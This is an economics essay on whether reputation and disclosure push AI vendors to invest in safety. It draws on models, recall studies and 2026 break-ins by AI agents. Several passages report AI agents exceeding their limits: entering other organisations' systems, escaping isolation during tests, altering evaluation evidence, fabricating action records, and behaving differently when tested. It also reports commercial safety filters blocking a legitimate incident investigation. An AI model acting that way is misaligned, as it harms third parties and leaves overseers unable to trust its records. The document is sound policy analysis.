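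Even when reputation gives a firm a reason to invest in quality, the firm may rarely do so. *Quality at Stale Prices* (Lukyanov, Shamruk and Logina, 2026) models a firm that sometimes supplies costly quality purely to improve its future sales. When the cost is only just low enough to make this worthwhile, the spells of good quality are brief, and most end because too much time passes without a sale. Halving the gap between the actual cost and the highest cost at which the firm would supply quality reduces the expected number of high-quality decisions over its lifetime by about 65%, but only when that gap is already small.

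### Hidden failures and copied choices

A seller that fears bad news can prevent failures or prevent people from hearing about them. Hauser (2016), in *Promoting a Reputation for Quality*, adds the second option to Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model. Bad news about a poor product arrives at a fixed rate unless the firm pays to suppress some of it. He finds that suppression and investment in quality are substitutes, since both reduce bad news. The firm never invests unless investing is sufficiently cheaper than suppressing. He gives the examples of oil and cigarette companies, which spent heavily on undermining research into the harm their products did.

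Suppose a vendor earns a margin of $1 million a month. At $D = 0.99$, its future sales are worth $99 million. If skipping safety work saves $50,000 a month and adds 0.001 to the chance of a traced harm, the expected loss of future sales is $99,000 a month, so the vendor does the work. Now suppose it can settle each harm for $2 million in return for the customer's silence. The expected cost of skipping the work falls to $2,000 a month, so the vendor skips it. A retailer that signs such a settlement may be fully compensated, but other retailers get no warning, and the vendor has less reason to protect them.

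Hiding failures can hurt the vendor as well. In Hauser's model, buyers know the firm has no reason to invest, so they distrust it even when they have heard nothing bad. The firm would be better off if it could commit never to suppress bad news, and it may gain from anything that makes suppression more expensive. A vendor could therefore benefit from giving up the right to silence its customers, provided buyers can see that it has done so.

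Buyers may also learn little because they copy one another. In the model in Pei's *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), each buyer can see what all earlier buyers chose but only a limited part of the seller's own record. If a distrusted seller delivers good quality, there is some chance that the next buyer will trust it, and once one buyer does, the rest follow. A patient seller will keep up its quality even if that chance is tiny, because the reward lasts so long. Pei shows that in some equilibria the chance shrinks as the seller becomes more patient, and trust builds so slowly that reputation is worth almost nothing to the seller. So patience, which lowers the premium in the formula, does not guarantee that the seller will benefit from building a reputation.

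Pei developed the model with shops in developing countries in mind, where buyers lack formal records. Retailers choosing an AI vendor may be in a similar position if they know which product their competitors use but not how often it has failed. Pei also finds that an unforgeable certificate of good quality solves the problem, but telling buyers only which inspected products were bad does not.

### Providers and the firms they supply

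The economic models so far have one seller, but the firm that deals with customers often builds on another company's AI model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a single provider that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost the agencies money through lost reputation or fines. Tsoy assumes that the provider loses no reputation and pays no damages.

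The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates its own fee for using the model and decides how much further safety training to pay for. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. More training data reduces accidents, but each addition helps less than the last. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

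Competition pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals, and it ignores their losses. In Tsoy's equations, with five firms and products that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a dollar off a firm's unit costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry. If accident costs fall in inverse proportion to the amount of safety data, the firm uses about 50% more data than would maximise industry profit. Competition also reduces profits, though, and adding more firms makes each one invest less in safety.

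The provider may invest too little in safety, because it can recover the value of that work only through the fees it negotiates. With equal bargaining power and a flat subscription, it keeps half of the gain. The agencies would benefit as a group from paying it to do more, but they do not, because each bargains separately. If the benefit to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount of safety data the provider uses, the provider uses about a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit.

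As long as the agencies do some training of their own, they make up for the provider's shortfall, so safety does not fall. But each agency does work that the provider could have done once for all of them. With enough agencies as customers, the provider may find it worthwhile to do so much training that the agencies do none. Any shortfall by the provider then reduces safety.

This is good news about ordinary errors, but the model covers only those that become predictably less frequent with more training, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Safety spending above the level that maximises industry profit may also still be too low for the public, because industry profit leaves out harm to customers and outsiders. And the agencies invest in safety only because accidents cost them money. If customers traced only a quarter of the accidents, and the agencies therefore bore only a quarter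 of the cost, the same equations imply that the agencies would choose half as much safety when they do the training themselves.

### Brands with much to lose

Large firms may be the exception, since some have margins big enough to make safety work worthwhile even in the table's demanding cases. Safety work on a model costs roughly the same whether the model has ten customers or ten thousand. If skipping it saved $1 million a month, a vendor in the table's fourth row would need a margin of about $51 million a month to make the work worthwhile. A startup doesn't have that margin, but a large software company might.

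Having many customers also makes failures more frequent. If carelessness adds a 0.001 chance of failure each month at each customer, a vendor with a thousand customers has a 63% chance of at least one extra failure in a month. If every customer left after the first failure, the required margin would be under two cents per dollar saved. But if only the customer that suffered the failure left, the vendor would lose a thousandth of its business each time, and its size would give it no extra reason to take care. The effect of size therefore depends on how widely news of a failure spreads. Klein and Leffler suggest that size also helps news spread, because the people a buyer talks to are more likely to have bought from the same firm if it is large. Size does not help with a single flaw that affects all customers at once, since having more customers does not make such a disaster more frequent.

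A shared brand can also put the profits from a seller's other products at risk. *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (Rasmusen, 2012) shows that a firm can use its reputation in one market to make quality believable in another, but only if it has a monopoly on at least one product. Suppose a vendor needs $51 of margin for each dollar it could save by cutting safety, and already earns $50 from selling office software to the same customers. If a failure of its AI agent would cost it both businesses, a $1 margin on the agent is enough. But customers who depend on the office software may keep buying it after the agent fails, which would weaken the vendor's incentive to make the agent safe.

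Buyers also have to work out which firms have a lot to lose. Klein and Leffler argue that spending on a brand is evidence of this, because a firm cannot recover the money if its customers leave. They suggest this is why shops with high-quality goods install expensive carpets cut to fit the premises. Heavy advertising likewise shows that a firm expects healthy margins. Price is weaker evidence, since a high price may reflect high costs rather than a high margin. When Jeremy Crane paid for the most expensive tier of Cursor, he could not tell how much of the price was margin that Cursor stood to lose.

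Some of the damage from a firm's failures falls on its competitors, even when the firm has a valuable brand. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that customers can judge a firm or an industry more easily than an individual product. A shared reputation is then a public good, and firms that take fewer precautions benefit from their rivals' higher standards. The paper considers an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station, in which one company's failure might damage the whole industry.

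Shared reputation weakens the incentive to take care in two ways. First, the careless firm bears only part of the loss it causes. If ten vendors share the lost business equally, the vendor at fault bears a tenth of it and needs ten times the margin to make care worthwhile. Second, a careful vendor can lose its business through someone else's failure. If there is a 1% chance each month that a rival's disaster will end the market for everyone, the vendor's future sales are worth less, and the margin it needs in the table's second row rises from $10.10 to about $20.30.

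If buyers can tell vendors apart and switch to a safer one, a failure hurts the vendor at fault and helps its careful rivals, as market discipline requires. If they cannot, the largest vendors still have the most reason to be careful, because a firm with half the market bears about half of any damage to the industry. A vendor with a 1% share bears only about 1%, even though its product could cause the accident that drives buyers away from all of them.

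## What customers did after public safety failures

How well reputation protects buyers depends on how many customers a careless seller loses after a failure. Some evidence comes from several failures in 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Both companies admitted it, and the press covered it widely. Few AI failures will be easier for buyers to hear about or to trace to a seller.

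### The break-ins of 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported the first of these break-ins. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion the company detected earlier that week. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not whose model the agent ran on.

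Five days later, in a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, which it had been testing with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI says that its security team noticed the activity internally, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies spoke. Reuters' sources say that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face published its post, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstructs events from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. By his account, OpenAI investigated, asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, and realised that it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI also admitted in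 a technical report that it had missed several warning signs (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

The Medicare break-in took much longer to become public. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, dates the break-in to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing its agents' past activity and had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The government told the public on 24 September, 97 days after the break-in.

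The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said its agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government had not noticed the intrusion on its own, and the prime minister said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

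On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Its head of safeguards later told an Australian parliamentary hearing that, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian websites (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir*, 2026).

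The victims could not have identified the models on their own. Hugging Face caught the intruder but did not know whose model it was, and Services Australia did not know there had been an intruder. Buyers learned that OpenAI was responsible because it searched its own records and disclosed its role. Customers who punish a seller for such a disclosure give it a reason to search less thoroughly next time.

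The seller also decides what counts as a security incident. SiliconANGLE contrasts the Hugging Face break-in with a case in which OpenAI's agents edited a wiki. OpenAI handled the break-in as a security incident and disclosed it publicly. It classed the wiki editing as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. OpenAI had traditionally treated misalignment as a research question to be covered in research publications.

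In late July OpenAI said it was finding a small number of other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, a broader category than credential use, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A customer that decided in July had therefore heard about only a small part of what OpenAI would report by the autumn.

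### Whether customers left

By early December 2026, no large customer appeared to have publicly said it had dropped OpenAI or Anthropic over the break-ins. This is weak evidence that none had, because a firm that moves its work to another provider has no reason to announce it, and AI companies do not usually publish how many customers fail to renew.

OpenAI's revenue grew. The Business Times reported that its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was over $40 billion in mid-August. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion in late September. That is a surprisingly large rise in under seven weeks, and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Even so, they make a mass departure of customers seem unlikely.

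Some firms were using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, but not obviously for safety reasons. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase run Chinese open-weight models because they are 60 to 90% cheaper than American ones. PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (2026) appeared a week after OpenAI's admission, which gave banks very little time to approve a new supplier.

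Hugging Face changed models because of the incident. It first tried to analyse the intruder's actions with leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead, and now advises other firms to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but the switch still moved work away from products with stricter safeguards. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that users can sometimes strip the safeguards from open models, which is one reason safety advocates worry about them.

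Hugging Face did not cut ties with OpenAI either. OpenAI admitted the company to a programme that gives defenders access to its models' security capabilities, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. A few days later he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and for the details of the attack, so that others could study it.

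The Australian government was both a victim and a potential customer. In November 2025 its Home Affairs department had cleared OpenAI's and Anthropic's products for use with official-level government information, and the finance minister planned to give every public servant access to generative AI, according to iTnews' *Gov reveals AI plan as Home Affairs pursues industry briefings*. After the Medicare break-in, the government ordered agencies to check their systems for weaknesses, starting with the most important systems, as Playtech's *După incidentul OpenAI, sistemele informatice intră sub lupă* reports. In November 2026 it accepted more than 15 recommendations from an urgent review. Those Infobae describes concern reporting, testing, criminal law and information sharing, and none restricts what agencies may buy.

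### Why growth does not show indifference

Rising revenue does not show that customers did not care about the break-ins, because revenue might have risen faster without them. If OpenAI's annualised revenue would otherwise have reached $75 billion, for example, the break-ins cost it $5 billion a year even though its sales rose by tens of billions. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the break-ins, and the market was growing so fast that even a large loss of customers could have gone unnoticed.

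A survey from before the break-ins gives an idea of how large. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes a poll of 100 technology chiefs at large companies by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which is an investor in OpenAI. The companies spent an average of about $7 million on language models in 2025 and expected to spend $11.6 million in 2026. OpenAI had about 56% of model spending, or $3.9 million per company. To sell the same amount in 2026 it would need a share of only

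$$\frac{0.56 \times 7}{11.6} \approx 34\%.$$

So OpenAI could lose about two fifths of its share of these companies' spending and still sell them as much as before. The technology chiefs already expected its share to fall to 53% in 2026, so a small decline after July would not show that the break-ins caused it.

Customers can also leave gradually. In the same survey, 81% of companies used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. A company that uses several providers can give its next project to another one and keep paying OpenAI for the old project. It would still count as an OpenAI customer, and its spending might even rise. Other customers may have wanted to leave but had months left on their contracts. The public had known about the Medicare break-in for only five days when Axios reported the figure of nearly $70 billion.

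The usual substitute for the missing comparison is a similar firm that had no incident. If OpenAI had grown by 20% while that firm grew by 40%, the scandal might explain the difference. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but it disclosed its own breaches nine days after OpenAI's admission. A customer worried about agents breaking into other systems had no clear reason to think switching between the two would help. Equal growth at both companies could mean that customers didn't care, or that they distrusted both equally and had no better alternative.

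Contract renewals would be better evidence of this than total revenue. OpenAI could use its own records to compare customers whose contracts came up for renewal just before 21 July with those whose contracts came up just after. If 90% normally renew and the news cut this to 87%, OpenAI would need about 1,770 contracts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, by the same formula as for the clinic's AI scribe. The comparison would miss customers who left later, after more incidents came to light, and the two groups might differ in other ways, such as if a new model came out in between.

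### Crashes, recalls and an emissions scandal

Economists have measured responses to safety failures in older industries, mostly through share prices. An event study compares a company's share price around the day of some news with the price expected from movements in the rest of the market. If the company's market value falls by more than the failure will cost in repairs, fines and damages, investors presumably expect other losses, such as fewer future sales.

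Air travel looks like a favourable case for market discipline, since a crash is public, immediate, easy to trace and kills the airline's customers. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) studied fatal crashes of US airlines between 1960 and 1985. The average crash cost shareholders about 1% of the value of their shares. They also compared passenger traffic before and after crashes. They found little sign that passengers avoided the airline involved when the crash happened before the US deregulated air travel in 1978, and only weak signs when it happened later.

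Passengers may have been right not to react much. One crash is weak evidence of an airline's future safety if all airlines fly similar planes under the same rules, just as one failure does little to change buyers' opinion of a vendor they already trust. But because passengers reacted so little, an airline could not expect to lose many of them after a crash. If airlines of that era took great care, the fear of losing passengers could only have been part of the reason.

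In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) examined US drug and car recalls from the late 1960s to the early 1980s and found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of replacing or repairing the products. A drug recall cost the maker around 6% of its market value. Competitors' shares also fell, which suggests that investors expected recalls to hurt the whole industry rather than send customers to rivals.

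Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) disputed part of this. They re-examined the car recalls, corrected what they considered errors in the data, and found little evidence that recalls significantly hurt shareholders. The response to car and drug recalls could also differ because many car recalls concern minor faults that a dealer fixes for free, whereas a dangerous drug may never return to the market. When share prices do fall, investors may be expecting lawsuits or stricter regulation rather than lost customers.

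Researchers have measured the effects of the Volkswagen emissions scandal more directly, using sales. In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that made them look cleaner in official tests than they were on the road. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimates that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart together lost US sales of very roughly 100,000 cars, worth several billion dollars, mainly because the scandal damaged the reputation of German engineering. The estimate comes from a model of demand for cars, which the researchers checked by comparing German brands with others before and after the scandal.

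Car buyers did react, but some punished companies that Volkswagen did not control. If AI companies share a reputation in the same way, a break-in by OpenAI's agents will also hurt Anthropic and smaller vendors.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Customers may respond to harm that could happen to them and largely ignore harm to other people. This sorting hypothesis would explain why the two companies seem to have lost so little business after the 2026 break-ins, since most of the organisations affected were not their customers. It follows from self-interest, as does the furniture retailer's choice of the unsafe agent when others bear much of the harm.

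*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that markets will do more to prevent accidents that harm customers than accidents that harm outsiders, and argues that large accidents of the second kind are the most neglected. In one example, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down, much like what later happened in July 2026. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in concluding that markets alone leave a gap. But many economists with no such interest also distinguish between harm to customers and harm to outsiders.

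Two event studies test the hypothesis fairly directly. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined how share prices reacted when British authorities announced penalties against financial firms. These authorities usually say nothing until a case is finished, so investors get the news all at once. On average, the firms lost about nine times as much market value as they had to pay, but only where the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. Share prices did not fall when it had hurt third parties.

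*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined companies that had broken US environmental rules. If customers mainly punish companies for harm to themselves, polluters should suffer little damage to their reputation, because most victims of pollution are not their customers. The companies' shares fell by about as much as the legal penalties would cost, with no sign of an extra loss from customers going elsewhere.

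Both studies support the sorting hypothesis, though they measure investors' predictions about customers rather than what customers did. They also deal with deliberate or negligent rule-breaking, whereas the AI companies' agents acted in ways their developers hadn't intended. Volkswagen is harder to classify because its cars polluted everyone's air, but the company had also deceived its own customers, whose cars became harder to sell. The scandal therefore can't show how buyers would have reacted to the pollution alone.

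Harm to customers does not always drive them away either. Airline passengers hardly reacted to fatal crashes, and after an AI agent deleted his company's data, Jeremy Crane said he would keep using AI every day. Cyprus Mail reports that a 2022 data breach in Australia affected 9.5 million customers of the mobile operator Optus, and that another affected about 9.7 million current and former customers of the health insurer Medibank. In 2026 it still describes Optus as the country's second-largest mobile operator and Medibank as its largest health insurer. Both may have lost some customers, but they kept their positions in the market.

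OpenAI's agents also harmed some of its own users. By mid-September the company had found more than 20 incidents, including one in which agents published 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей* (2026). If the sorting hypothesis is right, their publication should have worried customers more than the Medicare portal incident did. The effect would be almost impossible to find in sales figures, because so few users were affected and so many other incidents were reported at the same time.

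A buyer can still learn from an outsider's loss. An agent that ignores a refusal from a government website might also ignore a limit a customer has set. How much the 2026 break-ins should worry customers depends on how closely the systems involved resembled the ones they buy. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while some of their safeguards were off, and the Medicare agent was an internal one without the usual protections of public models. A buyer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had tested carelessly without thinking that its finished products were unsafe. Such a buyer will remain a customer, even if it cares a great deal about its own safety.

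### Pressure from governments, staff and investors

People other than customers can also penalize a careless company. OpenAI paused the training of its newest models in late September, after its agents had behaved unpredictably on US government websites. According to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, this was its second pause in three months. Pauses are expensive, and falling sales are unlikely to explain these two if revenue was rising as reported. OpenAI may have acted out of caution, or because it feared regulators, lawsuits or another public embarrassment.

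Staff can see things that buyers cannot, such as internal test results and records of what agents did, so they are well placed to object early, but they depend on the company for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of its rules on confidential information. Korbak says the company told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they had been fired for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety or speaking out. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outside investigators.

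Investors can press a company in private or demand a higher return for funding it. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange when the Hugging Face break-in came to light, so nobody can repeat the airline study on them. Like customers, investors can also overlook harm to outsiders. If a break-in harms only outsiders and brings no fine or lost sales, it does not reduce profits, so an investor who cares only about profits has no reason to object.

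Large public buyers have more power than ordinary customers because they can set conditions that a seller must meet to get a contract. Australia could have required every AI company that wanted to supply its agencies to report any incident promptly, but it chose to put the duty into law instead. It plans to require companies to report immediately when a model acts out of control and to let their models be tested. Infobae notes that the government has not yet given deadlines or penalties, or said what counts as out of control.

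Australia could pass a law regardless of what its agencies buy, and that law could also bind companies that sell nothing to the government. Buyers would not have to work out which company is safer. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary hearing in October that the company's response had not been good enough and that it would support mandatory disclosure. He said OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, whereas it had taken 83 days to tell Services Australia.

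## Disclosure, certification, audits and incident reporting

Services Australia found out about the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI told it. Companies may prefer to keep their failures quiet, but one with a good safety record has a reason to publish it. If every careful seller published its record, buyers could guess that the others had failures they did not want to report.

### Why silence should look bad

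*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed how every seller can be led to reveal its quality without any law, a process economists call unraveling. Suppose that five vendors sell agents worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a retailer, and that each can prove its agent's value at no cost. If all five stay silent, retailers will pay the average, which is 60. The vendors at 100 and 80 do better by publishing proof. The other three agents are worth 40 on average, so the vendor at 60 publishes too. That lowers the average to 30, so the vendor at 40 also publishes, and retailers can conclude that the one silent vendor has the worst agent.

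Good sellers leave Akerlof's market because they cannot prove that their products are good. Unraveling, in which the best sellers disclose their quality and the next best follow to avoid being mistaken for worse ones, would solve that problem. But it depends on proof being cheap and conclusive, and on buyers inferring lower quality when a seller discloses nothing.

Suppose first that proof costs 25. The vendors at 100 and 80 still publish. The vendor at 60 would keep 35 after paying for its proof, but it can get 40 by staying silent with the two worst vendors. So three of the five stay silent, and retailers cannot tell them apart.

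Weak tests can also mislead buyers when vendors choose which results to publish. Suppose vendor A's agent fails once in 100,000 tasks and vendor B's fails once in 10,000, and each vendor can publish the result of a 10,000-task safety test. A has a 90% chance of a clean result and B has a 37% chance, so one clean result is modest evidence of safety. But B can run the test repeatedly in private and publish only a success. With five attempts, its chance of getting at least one clean result is also 90%. Vendors could avoid the suspicion that they had hidden failed tests by publicly registering each test before running it, as medical journals require for clinical trials.

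Buyers also tend to be too trusting when sellers withhold information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes laboratory games in which people disclosed favourable information but often withheld less favourable information. Recipients were not suspicious enough of this silence. Sellers of mediocre products can take advantage of this by not disclosing their products' quality.

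### When few buyers understand the certificate

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, studies a market where certificates are always truthful but only some buyers understand them. It cites work by Fishman and Hagerty, who found that voluntary disclosure may fail when some customers do not understand it, and that compulsory disclosure can then make people better off.

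In the model, two firms each choose between a basic AI model and a more reliable one. The reliable model is worth $v$ more to each user because it makes fewer errors, but it is slower, which costs the user $\ell$, and it costs the firm $c$ more to supply. A share $\lambda$ of buyers understand the certificate and recognise the gain in reliability. The rest notice only that the model is slow. Averaged over all buyers, the reliable model therefore seems better by

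$$\Delta = \lambda v - \ell.$$

Buyers also prefer one firm or the other for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the software they already use, and $t$ measures how strong these preferences are. If both firms sell the basic model, each earns $t/2$. If one firm upgrades, its profit is

$$\frac{(3t + \Delta - c)^2}{18t},$$

before it pays for the certificate and the fixed cost of developing the reliable model.

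Suppose the gain in reliability is worth 10, the loss from slowness is 2, the extra production cost is 3 and $t$ is 2. The table compares a market where 30% of buyers understand the certificate with one where 80% do.

| | Neither firm upgrades | One upgrades, 30% understand | One upgrades, 80% understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the reliable model | – | 4.33 | 6.00 |
| Price of the basic model | 2.00 | 2.67 | 1.00 |
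| Share of buyers with the reliable model | – | 33% | 75% |
| Profit of the firm that upgrades | 1.00 | 0.44 | 2.25 |
| Profit of its rival | 1.00 | 1.78 | 0.25 |
| Total value created by the upgrade | – | 1.61 | 3.63 |

Each user of the reliable model gains 10 from it and loses 2 because it is slower. The model also costs 3 more to supply, so each of its users adds 5 to total value. The last row is this 5 times the share of users who have the reliable model, minus a small amount for buyers who end up with the firm they like less.

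When 30% of buyers understand the certificate, the upgrade creates value but cuts the firm's profit by more than half. The average buyer thinks the reliable model is worth only 1 more, but it costs 3 more to supply. The rival's profit rises by 78% even though it does nothing. With these numbers, an upgrade starts to pay only when more than half of buyers understand the certificate, and even then the firm has to recover its fixed cost.

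Zhang and colleagues call the result a quality trap, which better understanding reduces but doesn't eliminate. If the fixed cost is 1, neither firm upgrades at 30% understanding, although an upgrade would create 0.61 more value than it costs. At 80% understanding, one firm upgrades. If the fixed cost is 2, neither firm upgrades even at 80% understanding, although an upgrade would create a surplus of 1.63.

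A firm could try to teach buyers what its certificate means. But if raising the share who understand it from 30% to 80% cost 1.25, the firm's profit would fall from 2.25 back to 1, leaving nothing to pay for the upgrade. This is a reason for a public body or an industry group to publish comparable ratings, since a single effort would make every vendor's certificate easier to understand.

The model probably understates how much uninformed buyers respond to reliability. In the model they give it no weight, but a real retailer could hire a consultant or copy a bank that has tested the product. The model overstates the value of certificates because it treats them all as accurate, whereas some of the labels in the experiments by Erlei and colleagues were misleading. It also gives the whole benefit of reliability to the buyer, which leaves out retailers that understand the certificate but ignore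 it because other people bear the harm.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurant hygiene is the best-known test of what happens when buyers get a grade that nearly everyone can understand. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene inspection grade of A, B or C to display in their windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and customers became more responsive to differences in hygiene. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, because customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall.

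Restaurant hygiene grading was for years a leading example of disclosure that worked. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the evidence using more hospital records and data on illnesses that doctors must report to the authorities. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. When they applied the original method to Southern California counties that had not changed how they graded restaurants, they found the same apparent improvement.

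The reassessment removes the main evidence that grades affect illness, but it does not prove that they have no effect. Inspection scores may have risen because restaurants cleaned their kitchens, or because inspectors became reluctant to give a score just below the cut-off for an A once a lower grade could drive customers away.

Restaurant hygiene grades had advantages that AI certificates lack. They were compulsory, diners could read them in a second, and inspectors could see a dirty kitchen. Even so, their effect on illness is still in doubt after twenty years, so buyers can't assume that a long technical report on an AI system will reduce rare failures.

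### What a certificate can prove about rare failures

A few thousand ordinary conversations are too few to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but testers can imitate the shoppers who trigger the failure. If one shopper in 1,000 is a fraudster and the agent gives an address to one fraudster in 100, it leaks one address per 100,000 conversations. Testers who play the fraudster would need 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a leak, compared with about 300,000 for testers who behave like typical shoppers.

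This shortcut works only for dangers that the testers think of. If a test covers 80% of the ways in which vendor B's agent fails, and B fixes everything the test finds, the failure rate drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. B then passes the test, but its agent still fails twice as often as vendor A's. If B only teaches its agent to handle the exact requests in the test, the failure rate may hardly change.

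*Certified Uncertain*, Depp's essay for the Committee for Justice, argues that no finite set of tests can show that a changing AI system will behave acceptably with every user, tool and update. He is right about that, but a retailer choosing between two vendors only needs evidence that one is safer than the other, and a hard test that both take can provide some. Depp accepts that tests are useful for finding faults, but he objects to governments that treat a pass as permission to sell.

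An AI system may also behave differently in a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. In the fraud example, suppose the agent recognises nine out of ten simulated fraudsters as tests and refuses them all. Only 30 of the 300 conversations are then informative, and the chance of exposing the leak falls from 95% to 26%.

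The Hugging Face break-in shows that the record of a test can be unreliable too. OpenAI was testing whether agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and it meant to keep them isolated from one another. Depp recounts that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some looked into how to alter the evidence that evaluators would inspect. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that investigated, found that about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained fabricated records of actions. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model and had been told to hack, so the figure can't be applied to customer-service software. Certifiers still have reason to collect their own logs rather than rely on records that the tested system can edit.

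A test result applies only to the version tested, and a vendor can replace the model the following week. GPT-5.5 was due to spend 174 days in ChatGPT, less than half the interval between annual tests, so annual testing could miss such a model altogether. Retesting after every update would solve this, but a vendor that updates its agent monthly would need twelve tests a year.

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) borrows a distinction between three kinds of audit from a British government review. Governance audits check whether a company follows its procedures, empirical audits measure how a system affects people, and technical audits look for ways it can fail. Only empirical and technical audits give direct evidence about the system, but they are expensive and few have covered the most advanced models.

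A governance audit can still be worth having when failures are rare. Without waiting for an accident, an auditor could check whether a vendor tests each version before release, limits what its agents can access, and investigates near misses. A reviewer who went through Railway's sign-up steps could have seen that they steered customers towards the most powerful access token, months before an agent used one to delete PocketOS's data.

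Depp points to drug manufacturing, where American regulators hold that makers have to control and monitor the whole process to ensure quality, because tests on samples of finished pills cannot catch every variation in ingredients or equipment. Drug makers can measure how temperature or contamination affects a pill, but nobody has shown how much a given practice at an AI company reduces the rate of rare failures. A vendor with excellent paperwork may therefore be only slightly safer than one without it.

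### Who pays the auditor

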